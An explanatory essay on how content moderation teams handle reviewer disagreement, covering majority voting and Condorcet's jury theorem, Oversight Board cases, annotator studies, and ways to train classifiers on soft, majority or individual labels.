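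A rule can specify what moderators must know before they decide and still leave some cases open. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests how AI models apply moderation rules to images and text. Its annotators compared their disagreements on a pilot set to agree on criteria, but they did not have to agree on every case. If a decision would have required guessing at a user's history, identity or intent, they sent the case for review instead of labeling it. A moderation team could do the same with comments it can't judge without the thread. This would slow the team down somewhat, but it would avoid presenting guesses as decisions.

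### What stays split under a clear rule

Majumdar and colleagues tried to remove ambiguity before they labelled their Bluesky posts. Two of them independently labelled 100 pilot posts, discussed every disagreement and wrote a codebook with rules for edge cases such as artistic nudity, figurative threats and political criticism. They then labelled four sets of 1,000 posts. They disagreed on 31 of the random posts, 163 of those that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, 120 of the similar posts that it hadn't, and none of those from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities.

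Labelers disagreed on 3.1% of the random posts, more than the 2.7% that were unsafe by the final labels. Discussion resolved 21 of the 31 disagreements and led to further changes in the guidelines. A third author decided the other 10. The later sets had more disagreements, but they also contained far more borderline material, so the higher counts don't mean that the guideline changes failed.

Most of the disagreements involved rudeness, intolerance or threats. Bluesky describes rude content as impolite content "without constructive purpose", so the labeller has to judge the purpose of a harsh comment. Two of the researchers also had difficulty when they examined posts that one language model had classified as rude and another as safe. Each could prefer either model's decision, both or neither, and they made the same choice only 40% of the time. They were not moderators, but they knew the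 policy well, and that was evidently not enough to make them agree consistently.

For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) built seven datasets that keep annotators' disagreements instead of resolving them. Most cover subjects other than moderation, such as sorting bills and classifying images. For each task, ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 examples. The researchers collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items, and all five labels went into the dataset.

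Annotators still disagreed often. When they sorted posts from a Chinese question-and-answer site into 15 categories, four or more agreed on only 45% of the posts, even though the guidelines were the longest of the seven sets, at over 27,000 characters. On a yes-or-no question about whether a text revealed someone's disease, annotators split three to two on 20% of items.

Ke and colleagues argue that these splits reflect real difficulty rather than unclear guidelines, partly because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because five people can't all give different answers when there are only two or three options, as in three of the seven tasks, and an unclear sentence with two plausible readings would produce three-to-two splits. The pilot also had only 50 examples, so a gap in the guidelines that affects one item in a hundred would have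 a 61% chance of not coming up.

An example from Ke and colleagues shows how hard it is to know when a repair to the rules is finished. Annotators had to categorize a bill from the "Leisure Tea House". Three chose "Food & Dining", which covers drinks, and two chose "Culture & Leisure", which covers places such as bars and card rooms. Each category is clear enough on its own, but the tea house fits both. Ke and colleagues treat the split as a genuine borderline case, but one more sentence in the rules giving priority to either category would resolve it. Moderation rules overlap in the same way when a comment is both an insult and a fair criticism of a moderator.

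Other disagreements would remain however much detail the team added to the rule. If a rule forbids sarcasm meant to humiliate, two moderators can understand it perfectly and still disagree about what the writer meant, because they can't ask the writer. If it forbids serious insults, they have to judge how serious an insult is, and some comments will always be borderline. Banning every insult would settle those comments, but moderators would then disagree about whether "Did you even read the article?" is an insult.

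## What goes wrong when the majority vote is taken as the truth

A team can clarify a rule, train its moderators well and still split six to four on a comment. It then has to remove the comment or leave it up, and it usually decides by majority vote. That is a reasonable way to decide, but it is harder to justify treating the result as the correct answer when training or grading classifiers.

### Why platforms count votes

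Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. Meta estimates how often its enforcement on Facebook and Instagram is right by having people label each item in a sample of content it has acted on as violating or not. Because people sometimes make mistakes, two may label the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree.

Calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same result as asking three every time, since a third vote can't overturn two matching ones, but it costs less. If pairs of reviewers disagree on 14% of items, an item needs 2.14 reviews on average instead of 3. Majority rule is also easy to explain to a user whose post has been removed. May's theorem shows that, between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, favours neither option and lets one changed vote break a tie. A platform may want to favour one option,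 though. If leaving up a real threat is much worse than removing a joke, the platform could remove a post when just one of three reviewers votes to remove it.

Voting can also make decisions more accurate. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time and errs independently. A majority vote among three will be right 90% of the time, and among five 94%, because the others usually outvote a reviewer who is wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published a general version of this argument in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it shows that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if voters err independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right. The argument also assumes a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote.

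When voters are not equally good, the majority can be less accurate than the best voter. For example, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time does better alone than in a vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because the majority of the three is right only 82% of the time.

Misclicks and lapses of attention nearly meet Condorcet's conditions, so majority voting corrects them well. Many other disagreements break at least one condition.

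### The luck of the draw

If 60% of a platform's moderators would remove a post, a randomly drawn panel of three will vote to keep it 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32% of the time. The table shows how often a panel contradicts the majority of all moderators.

| Share of moderators on the larger side | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
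| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Small panels work well on posts that most moderators agree on, but they help little with closely divided ones. For a post that splits moderators 60–40, a panel would need about 65 reviewers to reduce the risk of contradicting the majority of all moderators to 5%. Small panels are also only slightly more consistent than single moderators on such posts. If two users write the same sarcastic comment and moderators are split 60–40 on it, separate panels of three will reach opposite decisions 46% of the time, compared with 48% for two single moderators.

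Whether a post stays up can depend on who reviews it. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men, with a caption stating that the aim was to reclaim the words. *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, describes five reviews of the post by different moderators, all fluent in Arabic. The first took no action, the second removed the post, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal.

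These decisions, counted as votes, favour removal by three to two. But Meta could have formed ten different panels of three from the same five people, and three of those panels would have voted to keep the post. The comparison is rough because the first moderator was responding to a report of nudity and may not have considered the rule on slurs.

The same luck affects Meta's precision figure. Suppose a sample of 1,000 removed posts contains 900 obvious violations and 100 posts that 60% of reviewers consider violations. Panels of three will count about 65 of those 100 as correct removals and 35 as mistakes, for a precision of 96.5%. Readers can't tell from that figure whether moderators wrongly removed 35 harmless posts or reviewers were divided over 100. Meta publishes a 95% range with its estimate, but the range describes uncertainty from sampling, not how many posts reviewers would disagree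 on.

When a dataset stores only the majority label, a six-to-four vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Much of the lost disagreement is about posts close to the line that a rule is supposed to draw. In HateXplain, a hate speech dataset labelled by crowd annotators, 42.6% of disagreement falls on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). If a subreddit later decided to tolerate sarcasm, its moderators would want to reconsider the removals with the closest votes first, but they could not find them. A team can easily avoid this loss by keeping the individual votes it has already collected, even if it acts on the majority's decision.

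### Mistakes that every reviewer shares

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and shared working conditions as common causes. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts Condorcet's result to jurors who share evidence. It proves that as a jury grows, the chance that its majority is correct approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually below 100%.

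Suppose the evidence is misleading for 5% of posts, and reviewers are right 90% of the time when the evidence is good and 10% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, a single reviewer is right 86% of the time, a panel of three 92% and a panel of five 94%, but no panel can exceed 95%. Adding reviewers makes the result worse on posts with misleading evidence, where a single reviewer is right 10% of the time and a panel of five less than 1%.

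The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a case of this kind. In January 2025, an Instagram user posted a poem spread over eight images that criticized Argentina's government and people's indifference to its policies. One image contained two slurs, for gay men and trans women, and Meta's automated systems sent that image to a moderator. The moderator, who could not see the other seven, removed it. The user appealed, and a second reviewer upheld the decision. When the Board took up the case, Meta's policy experts read the whole poem and restored the image. Ten more reviewers shown only that image would probably have agreed with the first two.

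Instructions can have the same effect as missing images. Meta told the Board that it doesn't ask frontline reviewers to infer what a writer intended, because guessing invites "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". Reviewers may consider intent only when it is clear from the content itself. This rule probably makes them agree more often, which is one of its purposes. But if a post is acceptable only because of an intention that reviewers aren't allowed to infer, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

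In the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta admitted that it had wrongly removed five posts from five countries. In one, a comment, an Ecuadorian user affectionately addressed a friend with a word that can also be a slur. Another was a Hindi video about a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a caste term. The Board chose these cases to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it is. Meta has launched a new system for measuring its precision and its reviewers' effectiveness, but the Board reports that Meta has not yet shared the data. If the people who check a sample of removals have the same training and see the same partial context as the people who made them, a tiebreaker will tend to count such mistakes as correct decisions.

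### When the best-informed reviewers are outvoted

Some posts depend on a word or reference that few reviewers understand. Suppose one reviewer in eight understands such a post and everyone else misreads it. About half of all panels of five will include at least one person who understands it, but fewer than 2% will have a majority who do. Usually only one person on the panel understands the post, and the majority label leaves out the vote of the one reviewer who could have corrected the others.

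In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) raise a similar concern about comments that may demean a particular group. They argue that members of that group are usually well placed to judge whether a comment is harmful, because it affects them most and they are likely to have relevant experience. But they may be only a small fraction of the annotators.

The researchers tried to predict how members of the group targeted by a comment would rate it. They used Kumar and colleagues' crowd ratings, along with the annotators' answers to questions about their background and views on online content. One model predicted an annotator's rating from the comment and a description of the annotator. A second model predicted which groups a comment targeted, so that the researchers could look up the predicted ratings of annotators from those groups.

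A baseline model that ignored who the annotators were missed the targeted group's average rating by 0.76 points on a five-point scale. Adding the annotators' backgrounds and survey answers reduced the error to 0.59. The most useful information was whether an annotator considered toxic posts a problem, closely followed by race. The differences between annotators were therefore partly predictable, not just random mistakes. Some of these differences may reflect general strictness rather than special knowledge.

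The study doesn't count how often targeted groups disagreed with the majority, so it can't show how often a majority label overrides them. The model that guessed which groups a comment targeted got the full list right for only 58 of 100 test comments. Fleisig and colleagues warn against replacing the opinions of group members with predictions. They suggest using the predictions to find comments that need more labels from a particular community or a decision by a human moderator.

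But members of a targeted group may disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed. They recruited 21 annotators from these communities and selected 100 posts containing each slur. Each annotator worked on one slur and answered several questions about each post, including whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech. The annotators answered that question twice, once supposing the author belonged to the group and once supposing the author did not.

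Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, did not exceed 0.33 on any question. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report posts by members of the group. Some annotators differed in what they knew. One recognized a reference to Beyoncé in a post that another took for nonsense. Others differed in how they felt about a word, and interviews with seven annotators linked these feelings to their upbringing, language and personal history. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community is not enough to provide a reliable gold standard.

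The annotators were a small sample recruited through networks for AI researchers. They received no training and weren't shown who wrote the posts or the surrounding conversations. They might agree more under a detailed rule, as Röttger and colleagues' crowd annotators did. Low agreement also doesn't mean a general panel would do just as well. For example, some annotators knew that one of the slurs is also British slang for a cigarette, and a reviewer who doesn't know this could mistake a post about smoking for an attack.

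The study also shows how one label can combine two judgments, one for authors who belong to the group and one for authors who don't. For one slur, the share of annotators who would report a post differed from Perspective API's score by an average of 0.42 when they assumed the author was a member, but by only 0.14 when they assumed otherwise. The classifier receives only the text, so it has to give the post the same score in both cases. A majority label for the text alone has the same limitation.

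### Who sits on the panel

If groups of people tend to judge posts differently, the make-up of a panel can affect its decisions even when nobody on it has special knowledge. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, tested this with judgments by 16,221 people from the same crowd data that Fleisig and colleagues used. Of the same comments, women wanted to remove 33% and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted to remove 39% and Black respondents 35%.

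The researchers then simulated moderation by drawing 20-person teams with different demographic mixes. For each comment, a randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. The researchers measured how much these removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

Even when panels of five decided by majority vote, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents still saw a smaller reduction than other respondents until they made up about 70% of the pool, and Black respondents saw a smaller reduction than White respondents until they made up about 60%. A pool that matches the general population would therefore protect these groups less than others by this measure.

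But the measure counts only what people gain from removals. A team that removed every comment would reduce perceived toxicity by 100% for everyone, and the measure would not count the lost speech, including reclaimed language that the same groups want to use. The respondents also gave their own preferences rather than applying a platform's rule. Trained moderators applying a detailed rule would probably differ less from group to group. The respondents had also rated too few comments in common to form real panels of five, so Chen and Lee had to estimate the missing votes.

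Some evidence suggests that a panel's political make-up matters too. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023), Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues told American crowd annotators that they were moderating for a website that was banning political content. Some annotators decided for themselves whether each tweet was political, while others applied Twitter's policy. The researchers then combined two or three people's answers for each tweet.

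Majority votes were about as precise as individuals when participants worked without Twitter's policy (0.75 against 0.73) and less precise when they used it (0.73 against 0.79). Under another rule, one team member's flag was enough to flag a tweet, and teams with mixed party affiliations had more than twice the odds of a correct decision. Among teams using the policy, precision under this rule was 0.95 for teams of Democrats and Republicans, 0.89 for all-Democrat teams and 0.75 for all-Republican teams.

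These results are hard to reconcile with the rule that the paper describes. Flagging a tweet whenever anyone flags it should catch more political tweets than an individual would, but also raise more false alarms. Yet the paper reports that without the policy, precision rose to 0.88 and recall fell from 0.69 to 0.41. Teams of three are also more likely to be politically mixed than teams of two, so some of the mixed teams' advantage may come from having an extra member. The study is a reason to check a panel's political balance, but it doesn't reliably show how much that balance matters.

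Researchers can control for politics by setting the political mix of annotators in advance. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* used 20 annotators per item, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. With six from each group, a researcher can see whether disagreement follows party lines. Few moderation teams could assign that many people to one comment, but a platform could do so for a small sample.

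### Other ways to settle a case

A platform that doesn't want to rely on votes can have an expert in the policy or the subject decide disputed cases, but experts also disagree. To establish the correct answers for their study, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues had two experts label a tenth of the tweets, and the experts agreed on about 76%. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed on about 91% of another tenth. They then divided the remaining tweets between them and labelled them separately. If they still disagreed at the same rate, about 9% of those "correct" answers depended on which expert received the tweet.

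Users may not accept the experts' authority either. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) compared people's views of decisions by paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. Some participants assumed that experts would have a liberal bias and that juries would tolerate more harmful content, although the statistical results on political affiliation were inconclusive.

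A senior moderator's authority comes from experience and responsibility for the community. Letting one senior moderator make the final decision should make decisions more consistent, but a classifier trained on those decisions will also learn that person's habits. Alipour and colleagues couldn't tell from the Reddit logs they studied whether senior moderators were right when they overruled newer ones.

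Deliberation relies on reasons instead of rank, so a reviewer who recognizes a reference can try to persuade the others before they vote. In the Argentine case, someone who had seen the whole poem could have changed the outcome. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which juries that deliberated reached consistent decisions across repeated trials. But discussion takes time, and people may respond to who is speaking as well as to what they say. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) found that overt political signalling limits the gains from working together. Votes cast after a discussion also aren't independent, so three matching votes are weaker confirmation than they would be under Condorcet's argument.

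Weighting votes by past agreement favours people who usually side with the majority, which would count against a consistent dissenter like Robin. Giving extra weight to members of a targeted group recognizes their experience and their stake in the decision, but someone has to decide how much they should get. *Jury Learning* (2022) leaves that choice to the moderator using the system, who specifies the mix of people on a jury. A model then predicts how such a jury would label a comment. The moderator can see whose views are being counted and has to defend that choice, which is hidden in an ordinary majority label.

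### When the rule's owner decides

A platform can reply that whoever owns the rule decides what it means, not a poll of reviewers. On this view, Robin could be right about sarcasm even if all five colleagues disagree. A vote shows only how moderators apply the rule, which is useful for training them but doesn't establish the correct label.

The post about Arabic insults supports this reply. Three of the five moderators voted against the post, but Meta's policy allowed people to use slurs in an empowering way or quote them to condemn them. An internal review found that the post qualified, and the Oversight Board called its removal a clear error. Meta couldn't explain what had gone wrong, because its reviewers don't record their reasons. The Board recommended translating Meta's internal guidance, which these moderators had only in English, into the Arabic dialects they used.

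But owners can examine only a small share of cases. Meta restored that post only because an employee happened to notice its removal and filled in a form. A company can have its policy experts label a sample for training or testing a classifier, but it still has to decide what to do if they disagree.

The Argentine poem shows how this can happen. Meta's internal guidance allowed slurs in posts that condemned the slur itself or other hateful conduct. Meta decided that the poem qualified because it condemned the government's rhetoric. The Oversight Board accepted this as a possible reading but thought it crucial that the poem also condemned public indifference. It found that the poem touched on several exceptions but didn't fit neatly into any. Meta and the Board both wanted to keep the poem, but the same difference in reasoning could lead them to opposite decisions on another post. The Board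 could settle such a dispute because its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its ruling would not prove that the policy had only one reasonable reading.

In a volunteer community, the moderators may set the rules together. Suppose six of them wrote "Don't be rude" without thinking about sarcasm, and they now split four to two on whether it counts. Condorcet's argument doesn't apply, because the rule had no settled meaning on this point before they voted. The four can legitimately decide what the rule will mean from now on, and the team can add a sentence saying so. Earlier comments will keep whatever labels their reviewers gave them, so the team would have to relabel the sarcastic ones before training a classifier on the new rule.

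## Training a classifier on divided labels

If the team relabels its sarcastic comments under the new rule and keeps every vote, some comments will still split the moderators, and the team will have to decide what a classifier should learn from them. It can leave them out, use the majority label, use the share of votes for each label, or train the classifier to predict how particular people would vote. Researchers have compared these options mainly on labels from crowd workers. The choice usually makes little difference to how often a classifier matches the majority label, but it makes more difference to how well the classifier predicts the votes.

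### Five targets and their losses

Training software compares a classifier's output for each example with a target, the output it should have given. A formula called the loss turns the mismatch into a number, and the software adjusts the classifier to make the average loss smaller. For a decision to keep or remove, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

Here t is the target and p is the classifier's estimated probability of removal. The loss is smallest when p equals t, and the correction to the classifier's raw score is proportional to the gap between them.

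The simplest option is to drop the comments moderators disagreed on and train on the rest, with a target of 1 for "remove" and 0 for "keep". Moderators were unanimous on only three of the eight comments in the earlier table, so this would discard most of the examples, including all those near the line the classifier is meant to learn.

Six reviewers voted to remove Comment C and four voted to keep it, so with majority labels it stays in the data with a target of 1. The classifier had scored it at 0.45, so the gap between score and target is 0.55, the same as if all ten reviewers had voted to remove it.

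With soft labels, the target for Comment C is 0.6 and the gap is only 0.15. Training raises the score towards 0.6 and would lower it if it went higher. Some researchers replace cross-entropy with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = t log(t / p) + (1 − t) log((1 − t) / (1 − p))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the moderators' vote and the classifier's prediction equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the vote. The entropy doesn't depend on the classifier, so both losses produce the same corrections. If six of ten moderators vote to remove a comment, training on a soft label of 0.6 is also equivalent to training on ten copies of the comment, six labelled "remove" and four labelled "keep", because the average loss over the copies equals the loss for a target of 0.6.

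A classifier can also predict each annotator's vote separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran describe several versions of this in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021). In the most successful one, all annotators share the part of the model that reads the comment, but each has a separate output layer. The loss is a sum over the annotators who labelled the comment:

L = Σ over j of [−yⱼ log pⱼ − (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)]

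Here yⱼ is annotator j's label and pⱼ is the predicted probability that j would vote to remove. Annotators who never saw the comment add nothing to the loss. For a new comment, the model predicts each annotator's vote and takes the majority.

The last option is to predict the verdict of a chosen group. The model in *Jury Learning* works like a film recommendation system. It combines numerical representations of the comment, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups to predict the toxicity rating, from 0 to 4, that the annotator would give. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. To find the verdict of a jury of six women and six men, for example, the software draws many such juries, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages. Fleisig and colleagues built a variant in which the group is whoever the comment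 targets.

### How mistakes enter a soft label

A soft label includes slips as well as differences of judgment. Let q be the share of reviewers who would remove a post on careful reflection, and e the chance that any one vote is a slip. The formula that Gordon and colleagues used to correct votes, turned around, gives the observed share:

s = e + (1 − 2e)q

At e = 0.12, the average estimate for the Jigsaw data, moderators vote against their own considered judgment 12% of the time. A post that everyone would remove on reflection therefore gets only 88% of votes to remove, and one that everyone would keep gets 12%. A 60–40 division changes only slightly, to 58–42.

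If e is the same for every post, these slips don't change how posts rank or which of them have a soft label above 0.5. They can change which posts reach other thresholds. Suppose a platform automatically removes posts with a score of at least 0.9. A classifier that perfectly reproduced these soft labels would never score a post above 0.88, so the platform would remove nothing. The platform could fix this by calculating q from s, but it would need an estimate of e.

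Reviewers probably make more mistakes on some posts than on others. Suppose everyone would remove a certain post on reflection, but it uses obscure slang that 30% of reviewers misread, so its soft label is 0.70. A second post, which 80% would remove on reflection and only 2% misread, has a soft label of 0.79. A classifier trained on these labels will learn to rank the contested post above the clear violation.

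Small panels make the problem worse. With three votes and a slip rate of e = 0.12, 32% of the posts that everyone would remove on reflection get at least one vote to keep, which lowers their soft label to 0.67 or less. The majority label is wrong for only 4% of them. Majority labels are therefore better if nearly all of a team's disagreement comes from slips, while soft labels make more sense if most of it comes from differences of judgment.

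### Keeping or dropping split cases

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, ran an early test of whether split cases are worth keeping in training data. They collected five crowd votes on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. To limit careless answers, they excluded workers who did badly on tweets that three experts had labelled unanimously. They built training sets of 900 tweets for each level of agreement, with half the tweets in each set labelled offensive by majority vote, and used them to train BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018.

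| Votes on the training tweets | Number of tweets | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| 3–2, with random labels instead | 900 | 0.505 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 |
| All three levels | 2,700 | 0.745 |

The classifier did much better with the labels on tweets decided by a 3–2 vote than with random labels, so those labels contained information. But adding these tweets to the unanimous ones lowered F1, and training on 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on 2,700 mixed ones. Even when tested on other 3–2 tweets, a classifier trained on 3–2 tweets had an F1 of 0.567, only slightly higher than the 0.552 of one trained on unanimous tweets.

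This is weaker evidence for dropping split cases than it may seem. Leonardelli and colleagues used majority labels throughout, so a tweet with a 3–2 vote had the same target as a unanimous one. Targets that matched the vote, 0.6 and 0.4, might have made the split tweets less harmful. Unanimously offensive tweets also take many votes to find. They made up only 8% of the tweets, even though the researchers had oversampled tweets likely to be offensive. At that rate, finding 450 of them takes about 5,600 tweets and 28,000 votes.

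### Majority, soft and individual labels compared

Four studies compared the remaining options on posts or comments that a platform might moderate. Davani and colleagues used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, 2022) used about 380,000 tweets and 1.9 million labels. It aimed to identify "marginally abusive" tweets, which Twitter could avoid recommending. The study mostly used raters who had labelled at least 2,000 tweets each, a workload closer to a moderator's than to a typical crowd annotator's.

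The other two studies date from 2026. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* used HateXplain, which has 20,148 posts. Three crowd annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *What Majority Labels Hide* used 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist.

The table shows how well the classifiers matched the majority label. Davani and colleagues did not test soft labels, and Shin and Schoenauer Sebag tested them in a separate comparison.

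| Dataset | Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels | Trained on each annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts | F1 | 0.573 | – | 0.595 |
| Tweets | Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.689 | – | 0.683 |
| HateXplain | Accuracy | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Arabic comments | Macro-F1 | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.774 |

The largest gain was on the Gab posts, where precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59 but recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60. Raising the threshold of the majority-label classifier would also have raised precision and lowered recall, so some of the gain might have been possible without modelling individuals.

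Davani and colleagues got mixed results on a second dataset, in which 82 annotators had labelled Reddit comments for emotions. The model with separate outputs beat the majority-label classifier on only two of six emotions. After the researchers excluded annotators with fewer than about 1,000 labels, it did better on four, but the differences were small. Training the separate outputs added little time, however. On the Gab posts it took 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the majority-label classifier and 158 for a version with a separate model for each annotator.

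Shin and Schoenauer Sebag found no significant difference on their main measure between majority labels, individual labels and labels from Dawid and Skene's model. In a separate comparison, soft labels raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.681 to 0.683. They still recommend soft labels, which is reasonable because a team with individual votes can calculate them without collecting more labels. The individual models beat the majority-label classifier before the researchers tuned each method's settings, but not afterwards, which suggests that they were more prone to overfitting. The study had plenty of data, and the researchers think individual labels might help more when data is scarce.

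On HateXplain, the models' averages are nearly identical, but their results differ more when unanimous and split posts are scored separately. The model with separate outputs was the most accurate on unanimous posts (0.83, against 0.80 for the other two) and the least accurate on split ones (0.55, against 0.58). On split posts whose majority label was "offensive", it was right only 25% of the time, compared with 45% for the majority-label classifier. One likely reason is that it included annotators with as few as 50 training posts. It also averaged the outputs for all 106 annotators, which can obscure a minority's view even if the model has learned it.

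The clearest benefit on HateXplain was lower confidence in wrong answers. On posts that divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", the majority-label classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate outputs. A platform could use the model's confidence to decide which posts to send to a person, but only if the model is noticeably more confident when it is right.

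HateXplain concludes that changes in training can't solve the problem and that annotation has to change, for example by using a graded scale of harm. A graded scale may well help, but the paper's accuracy results don't rule out benefits from soft labels, because it scores every model against the majority label. A model therefore gets no credit for correctly predicting a two-to-one split.

*What Majority Labels Hide* measures the gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators who called a comment sexist. The gap averaged 25 percentage points with majority labels, 23 with soft labels and 22 with separate outputs. Always predicting the median share would have given a gap of 37 points. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the actual share on split comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Accidental errors probably weren't a major problem, because annotators gave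 the same answer to 93% of repeated comments. This implies that about 3% of answers were such errors, so a comment that everyone would call sexist on reflection would still get about 97% of the votes.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of target in this study. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, received the annotators' definition of sexism and 24 labelled examples, with no further training. Its macro-F1 was 0.799, compared with 0.771 to 0.777 for the better of the two trained classifiers, depending on the target. The lead was small, and the model made different mistakes, such as flagging religious advice about modesty. A team that can afford such a model may gain more from switching to it than from training an older classifier differently.

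### Predicting individuals and juries

The gains are much larger when the goal is to predict a particular person's rating. *Jury Learning* trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' crowd ratings. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

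A version given each annotator's demographic groups but not their identity was off by 0.81 points. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from modeling individual annotators. Much of that gain may reflect how strict each annotator is, because Kumar and colleagues had already found that a fixed adjustment for each annotator made predictions far more accurate.

The researchers also asked 18 Discord and Reddit moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. On average, the share of non-White jurors in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries' predicted verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 14% of comments. This suggests that the choice of jury can matter, but not that the new decisions were better. The comparison changed the model as well as the jury, so the jury may not account for the whole 14%. The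 simulated jurors were modelled on crowd annotators, so the study provides little evidence of how well the method would predict moderators' decisions.

Predicting how individual annotators will label posts requires enough labels from each of them. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained a model of individual annotators on three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. This model was often confident about dissenting labels on posts where a majority-label classifier had been unsure. But on the dataset with fewer than 20 labels per annotator, it confidently learned more than one label for only about 12% of the posts that annotators disagreed on. Even the positive result is limited evidence that the model can predict new labels, because Anand and colleagues measured confidence on labels it had seen in training.

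One way around the shortage is to group annotators who tend to agree, then predict each group's label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tested this on 40 datasets covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. Models with a separate output for each group did better than models trained on the majority vote.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi, short for "Learning with Disagreements", is a series of competitions in which teams train models on divided labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third, which 15 teams entered. One task was to predict the soft label for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's own label. None of the four datasets was about moderation, although the previous edition had covered hate speech and misogyny.

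The table shows each system's error in predicting individual labels. For irony and inference, this is the share of labels the system got wrong. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which annotators rated on a scale, it is the average error as a share of the scale. The baseline always gives the most common answer.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Baseline | Overall winner | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
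| Irony in replies on Twitter and Reddit | 18,778 | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm in written responses | 7,036 | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Whether two questions are paraphrases | 500 | 4 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 500 | 4 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

The irony dataset is closest to moderation, because its annotators made yes-or-no judgments about social media replies and could see the post being answered. It also showed the smallest gain over the baseline. The winning team got 28.9% of labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. On the soft-label task, the winning team's predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a similar baseline.

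The much larger gains on paraphrases and inference came under unusually favourable conditions. The same four people labelled the items and explained their answers, and the leading systems used those explanations. The two test sets had only 50 items each.

Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, first on more than 40 other datasets, many containing varied human answers, and then on the competition's data. To predict an annotator's label, they filled the prompt with that person's past labels, on average between 16 and 35 depending on the dataset. They then combined the individual predictions into soft labels, as the other two top teams did.

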